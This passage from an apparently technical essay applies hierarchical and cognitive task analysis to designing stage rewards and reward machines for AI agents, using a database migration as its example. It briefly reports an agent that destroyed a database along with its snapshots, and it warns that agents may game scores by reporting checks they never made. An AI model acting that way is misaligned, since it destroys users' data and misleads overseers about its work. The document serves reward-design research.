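2. Get the stakeholders to agree on the task's goals and on how to measure them.
3. Choose sources of information, such as interviews, manuals, direct observation, accident records or simulations.
4. Draft the hierarchy as a table or diagram, including the plans.
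5. Show the draft to the stakeholders, and return to step 4 until they find no more mistakes or omissions.
6. Pick out the operations that matter most for the purpose of the analysis.
7. Propose explanations for likely failures, along with remedies, and test them if possible.

In step 2, the analyst asks what objective evidence will show that someone has reached each goal, and what happens if nobody does. The evidence supplies the tests in the finished table, and the consequences of failure determine how detailed the table should be. Annett argues that if the stakeholders can't answer these questions, they are unclear about what the system is for, and the whole analysis is in doubt. Stakeholders may also disagree. For example, a company's engineers might consider the migration finished when the application runs, while its lawyers want proof that the old data is gone.

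Interviews in step 3 have limits, because experts can't always explain what they do. Annett saw a case in which skilled operators weren't sure which cues they used for an important decision. The investigators blocked some possible sources of information, observed the effects, and found that the operators were unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

### The database migration as an HTA

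The table below applies the method to the migration. HTA numbers the overall goal 0 and the operations under it 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the analyst divides operation 3, its parts become 3.1, 3.2 and so on. The tests use checksums, which are short numbers computed from a database table's contents. A table's checksum almost certainly changes if any record does.

| No. | Goal | Input | Action | Feedback (test of attainment) |
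|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application runs on a complete and accurate new database, and the old one is gone | The company approves the move and blocks changes to the old records | Follow plan 0 | Operations 1 to 5 have passed their tests |
| 1 | A usable backup exists | Plan 0 begins | Write all the old data to a file in separate storage | Restoring the file to an empty database gives the same checksums as the original |
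| 2 | The new database has a full set of records | Operation 1 has passed, or operation 3 has found a difference | Empty the new database and copy every table into it | The copying program reports no errors, and every table has the right number of rows |
| 3 | The company has evidence that the copy is accurate | Operation 2 has passed | Compare the contents of every table with the original | A saved report lists every table, with matching checksums |
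| 4 | The application uses only the new database | Operation 3 has passed | Change the application's settings and restart it | A test order appears in the new database, and the application has no connection to the old one |
| 5 | Only the new database and the backup remain | Operation 4 has passed | Delete the old database | The server no longer lists the old database, and both the new one and the backup still open |

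**Plan 0:** Do 1, then 2, then 3. If the comparison finds a difference, repeat from 2. When it finds none, do 4, then 5. If three comparisons find differences, or if any other test fails, stop and call an engineer.

The limit of three keeps the agent from copying forever when the fault lies in the original data or the copying program. Annett reproduces an analysis of supermarket checkouts that includes a similar exit, in which cashiers refer problems they can't deal with to the supervisor. Beside this plan is a note that supervisors are not always at their desks, so the store should review how cashiers reach them. An agent that works overnight may also find that the person it should refer problems to is unavailable.

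Operations 2 and 3 show why overlap matters. If the goal of operation 2 were "the new database holds every record, unaltered", testing it would require the comparison in operation 3, and the same work would count twice. In the table, operation 2 therefore has a weaker test: equal row counts, which show that no rows are missing but not that the contents are right.

The test for operation 5 checks what should still exist as well as what should be gone. When Grigorev's agent destroyed his course platform's database, the automatic snapshots were deleted too. A test that checked only that the old database was gone would have passed.

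### When to stop dividing

An analyst could keep dividing any operation, even down to single keystrokes. HTA's general stopping rule, from Annett and Duncan's 1967 paper, is to stop when the probability that an operation fails, p, multiplied by the cost of the failure, c, is acceptably low. This p × c rule limits the analyst's work and directs it to the operations where failure would do the most harm.

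Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of up to 1 hour of work per operation. All the numbers below are invented.

| Operation | Failure | p | c (hours) | p × c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | The backup passes its test but is unusable later | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 2. Copy | The copy has missing or altered records | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 3. Check | A faulty copy passes | 0.05 | 500 | 25 | Divide |
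| 4. Switch | The application doesn't start | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 | Stop |
| 5. Delete | The new database or the backup goes too | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Divide |

The copy is twice as likely to fail as the check, but a failed copy does little harm because the check should catch it and the agent can copy again. A check that misses a faulty copy leads to the deletion of the only accurate live data. The harm a failure does therefore depends on what comes later in the plan. If the company removed the check, it would lose 500 hours to a faulty copy instead of 5, and the product for operation 2 would rise from 0.5 to 50.

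The analyst now divides the check into three parts and estimates how often each would let a faulty copy through:

- **3.1 List the tables to compare:** p = 0.03, so p × c = 15. The agent may rely on an outdated document that omits a table.
- **3.2 Compare their contents:** p = 0.019, so p × c = 9.5. The agent may compare only a sample of the rows.
- **3.3 Read the result correctly:** p = 0.001, so p × c = 0.5.

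The analyst can stop at 3.3 because the product is low enough. The other two parts are still above the threshold, but the analyst has found a specific cause for each and can propose a remedy, which Annett also considers a reason to stop. The remedies are for the agent to take the list of tables from the database itself and to compare every row. If these changes reduce both probabilities to 0.001, each of the three parts will have a product of 0.5.

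But the products for the three parts still add up to 1.5, which is above the threshold for a single operation. Because the rule applies to each operation separately, an analyst can make almost any operation pass by cutting it into enough pieces, so it is worth adding up the products again after dividing.

The products are also better for ranking operations than for forecasting losses. A weak check does harm only when the copy is faulty, which happens one time in ten, so the expected loss before the remedies is 0.10 × 0.05 × 500 = 2.5 hours per migration, not 25. After the remedies, it is 0.15 hours.

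Annett acknowledges that analysts often have to estimate p and c without data. Errors in these estimates matter less when the product is far from the threshold. The check could be left undivided only if p were below 0.002, so the analyst's estimate of 0.05 could be 20 times too high without changing the decision. The copy is closer to the threshold and would have to be divided if p were above 0.20.

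With an AI agent, a developer can often measure p. For example, the developer could give the agent 200 deliberately damaged copies of a test database and count how many pass its check. If ten did, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Someone who knows the company still has to estimate c and decide what loss is acceptable. The values of p × c could also help a supervisor decide where to place checks in a long run.

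The right level of detail also depends on who does the work. Annett notes that an analysis for training complete novices may need far more detail than one for studying how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. An analysis that stops at "compare their contents" may be enough for a database administrator but too vague for an agent that tends to check only a sample.

Analysts don't always use the p × c rule to decide when to stop. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, a study of how nurses in Kenya feed sick infants, three researchers stopped when they agreed that the description was detailed enough for its purpose. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* studied people with severe motor impairments who operated a robot. The researchers divided "feed yourself yogurt" into steps such as "scoop yogurt" and "bring yogurt to mouth",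 and stopped where the robot's time-stamped log of movements supplied the next level of detail, usually after only two or three levels. A software agent's log of commands could serve the same purpose, so the analyst would not have to write out every command.

### Reliability, validity and cost

Published analyses often omit parts of the method. Ainsworth and Marshall (1998) surveyed about 90 task analyses from the defense and nuclear industries. According to Huddlestone and Stanton, half of the military reports included an HTA, but only a minority of these had plans. Most of the nuclear HTAs had plans, and those without them seemed to cover simple sequences. Annett adds that only half the studies specified a stopping rule, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how these followed from the analysis. Missing plans are a particular concern for progress signals. Without its plan,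 the migration table would omit the repeat loop, the limit of three attempts and the rule for calling an engineer.

Beginners find the method hard. Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000) taught a small group of students the main features of HTA and asked them to analyze making a cup of tea or painting a door. Annett reports that they did poorly, especially at building a hierarchy. Many produced something closer to a flowchart, and most didn't write formal plans, although they may have forgotten to. A second group with better training did better but still had problems.

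Adams, Fisk and Rogers, in *Skill components of task analysis*, studied how 36 novices and eight experienced analysts analyzed cooking and communication tasks. Training improved the novices' work on some criteria, but their scores on others remained well below 100%. The experienced analysts also scored low on some criteria, perhaps because they had a more specific purpose in mind than the one the scoring was based on. In a related report, *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, the same researchers note that novices rarely stated how to tell whether a subgoal had been met unless told to, and some still didn't after instruction. A progress signal needs these completion tests, so a developer who commissions an HTA should ask for them explicitly.

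These studies gave beginners only brief training, so mistakes were expected. The results show that HTA takes practice, which fits Ainsworth and Marshall's impression that the people with the most human factors experience produced the most insightful analyses.

HTA is also slow. In a study that Annett credits to Stanton and Stevenage (1998), nine engineering students received up to four hours of training in 11 methods, and a week later used each one to evaluate a car radio. HTA took the most time, both as measured and in the students' ratings. The students preferred observation and interviews. A developer could save time by having a language model draft the analysis, but people who know the task would still have to check it.

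There is much less evidence on reliability (whether two analysts would produce the same result) and validity (here, whether the analysis identifies the real causes of failure). Annett regards testing the proposed remedies as the ultimate test of validity, but says analysts rarely, if ever, report the results. Stanton and Young, in *Is Utility in the Mind of the Beholder?*, asked 163 professional ergonomists about the methods they used. The 18 who replied reported using 27 methods, including HTA, but none of the 18 cited any published evidence that their methods were reliable or valid.

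In 2016, Stanton reviewed books on ergonomics methods published since that work and found very little change in how they reported reliability and validity. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* reaches a similar conclusion about methods for analyzing whole systems.

Some related methods have been tested more directly. SHERPA, for example, predicts the errors people might make at each step of an HTA. *Using SHERPA to predict design-induced error on the flight deck* (2005) found some evidence that its predictions were reliable and valid for aircraft cockpits. This suggests that an HTA can be a good enough basis for predicting errors, but not that two analysts would choose the same subgoals. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, found only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in three methods for predicting risks,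 but they did not test HTA itself.

Annett suggests that the best evidence for HTA's value may be its continued use in many fields over more than 30 years. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists applications including interface design, error prediction and workload assessment. This record shows that practitioners find the method useful, and convenience can't explain its popularity because it takes so much time. But people can use a method for decades without checking whether its results are right. A developer who plans to base rewards on an HTA could at least have two analysts divide the same task independently and compare their subgoals and tests.

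### A naval analysis that became a scoring system

The closest precedent in human task analysis for scoring an agent's milestones comes from naval training. Annett, Cunningham and Mathias-Jones (2000) analyzed the work of a warship's anti-submarine team, which had to escort a valuable vessel, such as a troopship, to a rendezvous. To measure teamwork objectively, they divided the task until they reached operations that depended on communication or collaboration.

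At the top level, the team has to identify threats and respond to them. Identifying threats has a parallel plan, because the team must keep scanning for new contacts while it classifies those it has already found. One operation lower down is the chart check. Its four entries in the table, slightly shortened, are:

- **Goal:** establish whether a possible submarine is really a known feature, such as a rock, wreck or pipeline.
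- **Measure:** the team carries out the procedures correctly, resolves conflicting information and informs other units.
- **Teamwork:** the sonar operator passes the information to the sonar director, who confers with the principal warfare officer. That officer calls for the check. Others then plot the position, examine the radar returns and look in that direction, and all of them report back.
- **Plan:** if the chart shows no such feature, respond to the threat. If the information is inconsistent, investigate further.

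The researchers turned the analysis into a scoring system based on the team's observable behavior. Instructors could then support their comments by citing specific things the team had or hadn't done, such as failing to inform other units.

Annett and Stanton, in *Team Work*, distinguish what a team accomplishes (its product) from how it behaves (its process). This resembles the distinction between outcome rewards and process supervision. A team that skips the chart check may still bring the troopship safely to the rendezvous if no submarine is nearby, but scoring the process can reveal the omission.

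Annett's chapter is a limited precedent because it gives no figures on whether two instructors would score a team alike, or whether teams with higher scores were better at finding submarines. The scores also served as feedback for people, who had little reason to exploit a loophole in the wording. An agent in training may repeat a task thousands of times and learn any behavior that raises its score, including reporting a chart check it never made.

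The measure also relies on the instructor's knowledge. An experienced warfare officer can judge whether a team carried out the procedures correctly and resolved conflicting information, but the table doesn't give the standards for judging this. A program or a less experienced supervisor would need them in writing.

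## How cognitive task analysis recovers expert judgement

The naval scoring system relied on instructors who already knew what a good chart check looked like. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a way to write that knowledge down.

### What a list of goals leaves out

An HTA of firefighting might include the subgoal "find everyone inside the building", but the crew also has to know where to look first. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) gives an example from interviews with fire commanders about an explosion in a row of offices. Novices tend to start at the source of the explosion and work outward, because that is right for most incidents. An experienced commander checks the safety data sheets for dangerous chemicals, then starts the search where people are most likely to be. Inside, searchers stop, hold their breath and listen, because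 novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

Experts know which cues matter, when to abandon the usual routine, what mistakes a novice will make and when a piece of work is good enough to move on. They rarely volunteer any of this, partly because much of it doesn't feel to them like making a decision.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that experts in the field seldom described considering more than one option at a time. They recognised a situation as typical, and so knew what to aim for, what to watch and what to do. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander first thought of the usual harness but realised it wouldn't work, then rejected a second piece of equipment, then imagined using a ladder belt and chose that. The commander never compared the three side by side,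 so an interviewer who asked how the commander had weighed them would be assuming a comparison that didn't happen.

### The critical decision method

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, therefore base the interview on a real event. They adapted John Flanagan's critical incident technique of 1954 by adding questions about cues and judgements. The interviewer goes over one incident several times, for up to two hours, and asks for something different on each pass. Klein and MacGregor's earlier report describes the procedure:

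1. **Choose an incident.** It should be a case in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. The researchers usually looked for one from the previous three months, although people seemed to remember such incidents well even after a year.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The expert tells it from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.
3. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer puts the events in order and notes what the expert could see or knew at each point. This often exposes gaps and contradictions in the story.
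4. **Ask how the expert understood the situation.** The interviewer looks for the cues that changed this understanding. A commander may realise, for example, that a fire is too advanced to put out, and switch to evacuating the building.
5. **Ask about decisions.** These include any point at which someone else might have acted differently, even if the expert saw only one option. The interviewer asks why the expert acted that way and where a novice would go wrong.

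Other questions cover which earlier incidents came to mind, what information the expert wished they had, and what would have happened if nobody had acted. One commander, for example, moved a crowd back after remembering an earlier fire in which a billboard crashed into the street when its supports burned through.

These interviews can produce an inventory of cues. Klein and MacGregor describe one from a study of paramedics, which listed signs of a heart attack that can appear before the standard symptoms and became the basis for a training video. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports 41 cues from interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria, including signs of danger and features of the surroundings. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers who are expert at debugging complex systems.

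### An invented interview about checking the copy

Suppose an analyst interviews Maria, a database administrator, about operation 3 in the migration, checking the copy. In the HTA table, the test for this operation is a saved report that lists every table with matching checksums. Maria recalls a night when "the check came back clean, but it was wrong". On the second pass, she and the analyst build this timeline:

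| Time | Event | Maria's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | She starts comparing 200 tables | The copy is probably sound |
| 22:12 | The report shows matching checksums for every table | Something is wrong with the comparison |
| 22:15 | She finds that the program has compared the old database with itself | Nobody has checked the copy yet |
| 23:00 | A corrected comparison finds differences in three tables | Something may have interrupted the copy |
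| 23:20 | She copies the three tables again, and the same rows differ | The copying program is altering the data |
| 23:30 | She sees that all these rows contain accented letters, and corrects the program's text setting | The next copy should match |

The analyst then asks why Maria distrusted a perfect report. She says it came back in two minutes, when reading that much data should have taken about 40. Before she ran the corrected comparison, she changed one record in a spare copy to make sure the program would detect the change.

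The analyst also asks Maria when she would have kept copying. She says that if different rows had failed the second time, she would have suspected an unreliable connection and tried again. A new colleague might have accepted the first report and deleted the old database. Another might have left the three troublesome tables out of the comparison to get a clean result.

Her answers give the analyst four criteria to add:

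| Judgement | Novice's mistake | Maria's cue or strategy | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program compare the right things? | Trust any clean report | It finished too quickly | The report identifies both databases, and they are different |
| Can the program detect a fault? | Assume that it can | Change a record in a spare copy | The program finds the changed record |
| Is it worth copying again? | Repeat until the report is clean | See whether the same rows fail | If the same rows fail twice, find the cause before copying again |
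| Does the report cover everything? | Leave out tables that fail | Look at the rows that differ | The report covers every table and column, or a person has approved the exception |

At 22:12, Maria already had the report that the HTA table requires, but nobody had checked any records in the new database. An agent that followed the table would have switched the application over and deleted the old data. The third criterion also changes the plan, which let the agent make three comparisons before calling an engineer, whatever differences it found.

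The analyst still has to turn Maria's cues into usable criteria. "The comparison takes at least 40 minutes" would be a poor criterion, because a small database takes less time to compare and a slow program can run that long while comparing the wrong data. Maria used the time as a reason to check the settings, and the criterion should cover what she found there.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

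Critical decision interviews take practice, and new interviewers often struggle to find a suitable incident. In the 1990s, the US Navy wanted a version that its course designers could use without a background in psychology. Militello and Hutton presented the result, applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (1998). It consists of three shorter interviews and a table for combining the results. Militello explains in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) that analysts can use the interviews together or separately.

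The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and identifies the ones that require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and shows the interviewer where to spend the remaining time. For the migration, Maria might pick out the check and the switch to the new database.

The second interview, the knowledge audit, collects short examples of expertise instead of one long story. Its questions come from research on how experts differ from novices. The answers below are invented.

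| Topic | What the interviewer asks about | Possible answer about a migration |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | How a situation arose and where it is heading | At this rate, the disk will be full before the copy finishes |
| Big picture | How the parts affect each other | The monthly billing run will change records during the copy |
| Noticing | Cues that novices miss | One table is much smaller than it was last week |
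| Job smarts | Efficient ways of working | Copy the most troublesome table first |
| Improvising | When to depart from the procedure | Use a quiet holiday to run the full comparison early |
| Self-monitoring | Noticing one's own poor performance | After midnight, ask a colleague to read the delete command |
| Anomalies | Unusual events, or expected events that don't happen | No warnings at all, although old data always produces some |
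| Equipment | When tools mislead | The progress bar reaches 100% before the last records arrive |

For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find it hard. In an early version, the question about novices came first, which made the expert switch to the novice's point of view and back again. The researchers reversed the order because the original one confused interviewers.

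In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared incident. The incident can be a written description, because Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered much less than difficulty. The expert lists the main events and, for each one, explains what to do, what is happening, which cues show it and what mistakes a novice might make. If several experts work through the same incident, the interviewer can see where they disagree. For example, an analyst could give other administrators the records of Maria's night up to 22:12 and ask what they would do next.

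Finally, the analyst combines the interviews in a cognitive demands table. It usually has columns for the difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. Analysts can change the columns to suit the project. For example, the table from Maria's interview has a column for new criteria.

### How much experts leave out

Experts leave out a great deal even when they try to be thorough. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, then did a CTA interview.

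From the interviews, the researchers compiled lists of essential steps and decisions, and checked how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching:

| Surgeon | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon explained how | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The list of decisions included whether the bowel was clean enough to examine and how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm. A description of the steps can easily hide such judgements. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to people losing conscious access to parts of a skill as practice makes it automatic.

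The percentages depend on the lists. The researchers found no accepted standard for the procedure, so they relied on the same three surgeons. Only one analyst conducted the interviews. If the analyst considered one surgeon's personal habit essential, the others would appear to have omitted a step.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a broader standard. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. They interviewed these experts and recruited three more surgeons to help compile a list of 46 items, only five of which were decisions. While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on the list.

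When the experts in this study described the procedure without help, they mentioned 44% of the items on average. The interviewer's questions raised this to 66%, or about ten more items per expert. An analysis based on one expert would still have missed a third of the list.

Interviewing more experts should fill some of the gaps. If each expert mentioned 66% of the items and their omissions were unrelated, two experts would cover 88% (1 − 0.34²) and three would cover 96%. Real coverage is probably lower, because experts are likely to have automated many of the same steps. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that an analysis needs two to five experts, but did not know how many surgery requires.

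More interviews also bring in more personal habits. If only Maria changes a record to test the comparison, the analyst can't tell whether her colleagues forgot to mention this step or consider it unnecessary. The analyst should ask them about it before making it a criterion.

### Evidence from training

Teaching people the cues and decisions that experts report in these interviews improves their performance, which suggests that experts do not merely invent them. A meta-analysis compared training based on CTA with training whose designers had chosen and organised the content in other ways. People who received CTA-based training scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average (Hedges's g = 0.87), which is a large effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in the CTA group would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

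The effect varied substantially with the CTA method and the type of training, so the average of 0.87 is a poor forecast for any particular course. It also doesn't show which part of the analysis helped. A course based on CTA may work better because it includes steps that other courses omit, even if some of the experts' explanations are wrong.

The result is still good evidence that CTA finds material worth teaching, but it is weaker evidence that the same material would work as a scoring standard. A trainee who reads "make sure the comparison is working" can fill in the details with common sense, while a program that scores an agent needs an exact definition of "working".

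### How far to trust experts' accounts

An expert who describes an incident already knows how it ended. Maria knows that the first comparison was faulty, so the two-minute report may seem more suspicious to her now than it did then. Perhaps she opened the settings for another reason and found the mistake by luck. The timeline reduces this problem because she has to say what she knew at each point, but it relies on the same memory. A simulation interview is a better safeguard because the expert doesn't know the outcome. In software work, the analyst can also check the logs. If they show that Maria opened the settings straight after the report arrived, they support her account, but they can't prove why she opened them.

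Experts may also give a plausible reason that is not the real one. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that cues were particularly hard to recover when experts had acted on recognition, and easier when they had had time to deliberate. The method therefore works least well for the fast, automatic judgements that experts are also most likely to omit. The operators in Annett's example could not have named their cue in an interview, because they did not know they were listening to their machinery.

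*Use of the critical decision method to elicit expert knowledge* (Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt, 1998) reviews two kinds of evidence that defenders of the method cite. According to Militello, people described incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. In other studies, independent nurses judged the findings from interviews with their colleagues to be accurate, useful and specific, and the findings included skills missing from existing training materials. This evidence makes it unlikely that experts make up a new story each time. But a person can repeat a wrong explanation, and nurses who share a mistaken belief will confirm it.

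An experiment is more convincing. A developer could prepare a set of comparisons, some valid and some faulty, and show the running time to only half of a group of administrators. If that half catches more of the faulty comparisons, the running time is a useful cue, whether or not it alerted Maria. Criteria for an agent need the same test. The requirement that the report identify two different databases is useful if it catches faulty checks, even if Maria has misremembered how she thought of it.

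Experts are a poor source of the probabilities in the p × c rule, because the critical decision method selects unusual incidents and, as Klein and MacGregor warn, people overestimate the frequency of events they remember vividly. Maria's story shows that someone can compare a database with itself, but not how often it happens. Logs and tests can show whether it happens in one migration in 20 or one in 2,000.

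The time that cognitive task analysis takes is another serious objection. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis, and they cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. A developer can reduce this time by interviewing experts only about the operations that HTA's stopping rule marks for further division, which in the migration were the check and the deletion. ACTA is faster, but Militello and colleagues suspect that it gives more superficial results than the critical decision method, though they had not measured how much it misses.

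Their own evaluation shows how much can depend on the interviewer. They recruited 23 graduate students who knew nothing about CTA or the jobs they were to study, and gave them all a two-hour introduction. Eleven then attended a six-hour ACTA workshop, while the other 12 planned interviews in their own way. Each student led one interview and observed another, with either fire commanders or naval electronic warfare technicians, and then wrote training materials.

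The ACTA group did well on several measures. Raters classified 93% of the entries in its cognitive demands tables as about thinking rather than facts or actions. An expert judged 92% of its learning objectives for firefighters accurate. The figure for the naval job was only 54%, which the researchers attribute partly to students misusing technical terms.

However, the researchers found few differences between the ACTA group and the students who had planned their own interviews. The groups were small and individual students varied widely, so the study could have missed a real advantage. Both groups had also learned to fill in a cognitive demands table, and the second group may have learned from it what to ask about. The study shows that beginners can collect useful material after a day of training, but it gives little reason to think that ACTA's questions are better than those a sensible interviewer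 would write.

Students using ACTA also did not usually identify the same difficulties as each other, perhaps because each had heard only two experts rather than the three to five the researchers normally recommend. A developer could have two analysts interview different experts and compare the resulting criteria, as with the subgoals in an HTA.

Experts can also disagree with each other. Two naval instructors who rated the importance of the students' changes to a training manual agreed only 34% of the time. They had served on different types of ship and taught different courses, so each had a different job in mind. Database administrators at a bank and at a small online shop might disagree just as much about how thorough a check should be. A developer should therefore interview people who do the work in the setting where the agent will be used.

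## Turning a task analysis into stage rewards

A developer with a finished HTA and a list of expert criteria still has no reward. The table lists when each operation starts and how to tell that it has finished, but training needs a number after every action. The developer first has to track which stage the agent has reached, which a reward machine can do. The developer then has to decide how much reward to give for each change of stage, and a poor choice can teach an agent to undo its own work.

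### What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version with five parts:

- **U**, a finite set of working states
- **u₀**, the state in which every run starts
- **F**, a set of terminal states in which a run ends
- **δᵤ**, a rule that takes the current state and the events that are now true, and gives the next state
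- **δᵣ**, a rule that takes the same two inputs and gives a reward

A separate labelling function, L, takes the environment's state, the agent's action and the resulting state, and returns the set of events that are true. If the machine is in state u and the agent's action a changes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to state δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, the run ends with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. Reaching the office without coffee leaves the machine in u₀, because u₀ has no rule for that event.

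### Translating an HTA

Most parts of an HTA have a natural counterpart in a reward machine. The mapping below is new. HTA and reward machines come from separate fields, and no published work appears to have combined them or tested the result.

| In the HTA | In the reward machine | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | An event that is true or false | The restored backup matches the original |
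| Input | The moves that lead into a state | Copying starts after the backup passes or a comparison fails |
| Fixed sequence (1 > 2) | One state after another | Copy, then check |
| Choice (1 / 2) | A separate move for each option, or one move if both options end in the same test | Copy a table in one go or in batches |
| Any order (1 : 2) | A state for each combination of finished operations | Neither table copied, customers only, products only, both |
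| Parallel (1 + 2) | A move that requires several tests to hold together | The copy is complete and the disk still has free space |
| Repeat | A move back to an earlier state | A failed comparison leads back to copying |

The HTA's action column has no counterpart. The machine tests only results, so the agent can choose its own method.

When a plan allows operations in any order, the number of combinations of completed operations doubles with each operation added. A machine that tracks these combinations needs four states for two tables and 1,024 for ten, and would be impossibly large for 200. But the copied tables are already visible in the new database, so the machine can use a single test, that every table has the right number of rows, and store only facts that can't be read from the environment.

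Toro Icarte and colleagues applied this flexibility to ten crafting tasks that an earlier study had written as fixed sequences. To make a bridge, for example, the agent had to get iron, then get wood, then use a factory. They removed the unnecessary orderings, so the agent could collect the iron and wood in either order.

Reward machines can also represent nested goals. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022), one machine can call another, much as an analyst can define "copy table" once and reuse it. In the paper's experiments, agents learned faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with an equivalent single machine.

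### The machine for the migration

The state machine for the database migration has nine working states: Back up, Copy 1 to 3, Check 1 to 3, Switch and Delete. It has two terminal states, Done and Engineer.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Back up | The restored backup matches the original | Copy 1 |
| Copy 1, 2 or 3 | The copying program reports no errors, and every row count is right | Check with the same number |
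| Check 1, 2 or 3 | The report lists every table, with matching checksums | Switch |
| Check 1 or 2 | The report shows a difference | Copy 2 or 3 |
| Check 3 | The report shows a difference | Engineer |
| Switch | A test order appears in the new database, and the application has no connection to the old one | Delete |
| Delete | The server no longer lists the old database, and both the new one and the backup open | Done, with a reward of 1 |
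| Any | Any other test fails, or the old database disappears before the Delete state | Engineer |

The numbered states enforce the limit of three comparisons. A reward machine can't count indefinitely, but it can count to three if it has a separate state for each attempt.

Writing the machine requires specifying two details that the HTA table leaves implicit. One is when to run each test. Halfway through copying, the row counts don't match, even though the agent hasn't failed. Each test therefore needs two events, "passed" and "failed", which both stay false until the test is run.

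The machine records that a test passed but doesn't track whether the result still holds. If an agent deletes the backup while copying, the machine stays in its Copy state. The last test detects the deletion by opening the backup again. For the same reason, if the agent can change records after the check, the developer should add a transition from the Switch state back to the Copy state.

Expert criteria can also add moves. Maria's rule was to find the cause if the same rows differ twice. That rule would add an event, "the same rows differ again", and a state in which the agent has to explain the difference before it copies anything.

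### Telling identical-looking states apart

The machine's state records whether the agent has checked the copy, which the databases' contents don't show. The machine stays in Check until the first clean report, then moves to Switch. A second clean report earns no reward because it doesn't move the machine out of Switch.

The reward may depend on history if the state is s alone, but it is Markov if the state is the pair (s, u). The agent also needs both, so its policy becomes π(a | s, u), the probability of action a given the environment's state s and the machine's state u. An agent that can't see u may be unable to tell whether to check the copy or switch the application.

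*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such memory helps. An agent in a small grid had to reach a triangle and then a circle, and a vision-language model scored its progress from images in shuffled order. Across 200 ideal runs, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order. Coloring each visited object yellow, so that the image showed where the agent had already been, raised the correlation to 0.88. Splitting each run at the triangle and scoring the two halves separately raised it to 0.99.

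### Machines written by a language model

Writing a reward machine by hand takes time, and mistakes in it can cause unwanted behavior. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, instead infer both the machine and its events from an agent's behavior. Their method requires an agent that already does the task well, and they demonstrate it only in grid worlds.

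RM-VLM starts from a written instruction instead. A language model lists the relevant events and writes a machine that uses them. A vision-language model then identifies which events are true from images of the environment. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had the language model write ten machines for each of 12 tasks and compared them with machines written by experts. Of the 120 machines, 114 matched the experts' version on every possible sequence of events, and the other six were malformed. When the researchers gave the model the experts' list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

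The researchers then trained agents on the 12 tasks. They compared RM-VLM with imitation of the recorded behavior and with two rewards that came from asking a vision-language model about the whole task: how far it had advanced, or whether it was complete. These are the success rates for four of the tasks:

| Task | Imitation | Progress score | Completion judge | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green, then a blue triangle | 22% | 31% | 14% | 100% |
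| Put a cube in a drawer | 4% | 6% | 2% | 87% |
| Close and lock a drawer and a window | 9% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| Pick up three balls in order, but never a box | 16% | 18% | 18% | 56% |

RM-VLM did best on all 12 tasks, but the agents trained with the experts' machines, not the generated ones. The results therefore measure the benefit of a correct breakdown with separate tests. The 114 matches show that a language model can often write such a breakdown for short, clearly worded tasks. None of the instructions left out a step that only an expert would know, as "move the database" does.

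### When the tests are wrong

If even one test passes when it should have failed, the machine can move to the wrong state, and every later reward then depends on that mistake. One remedy is to keep a belief, a probability for each state the machine might be in, and update it after each test.

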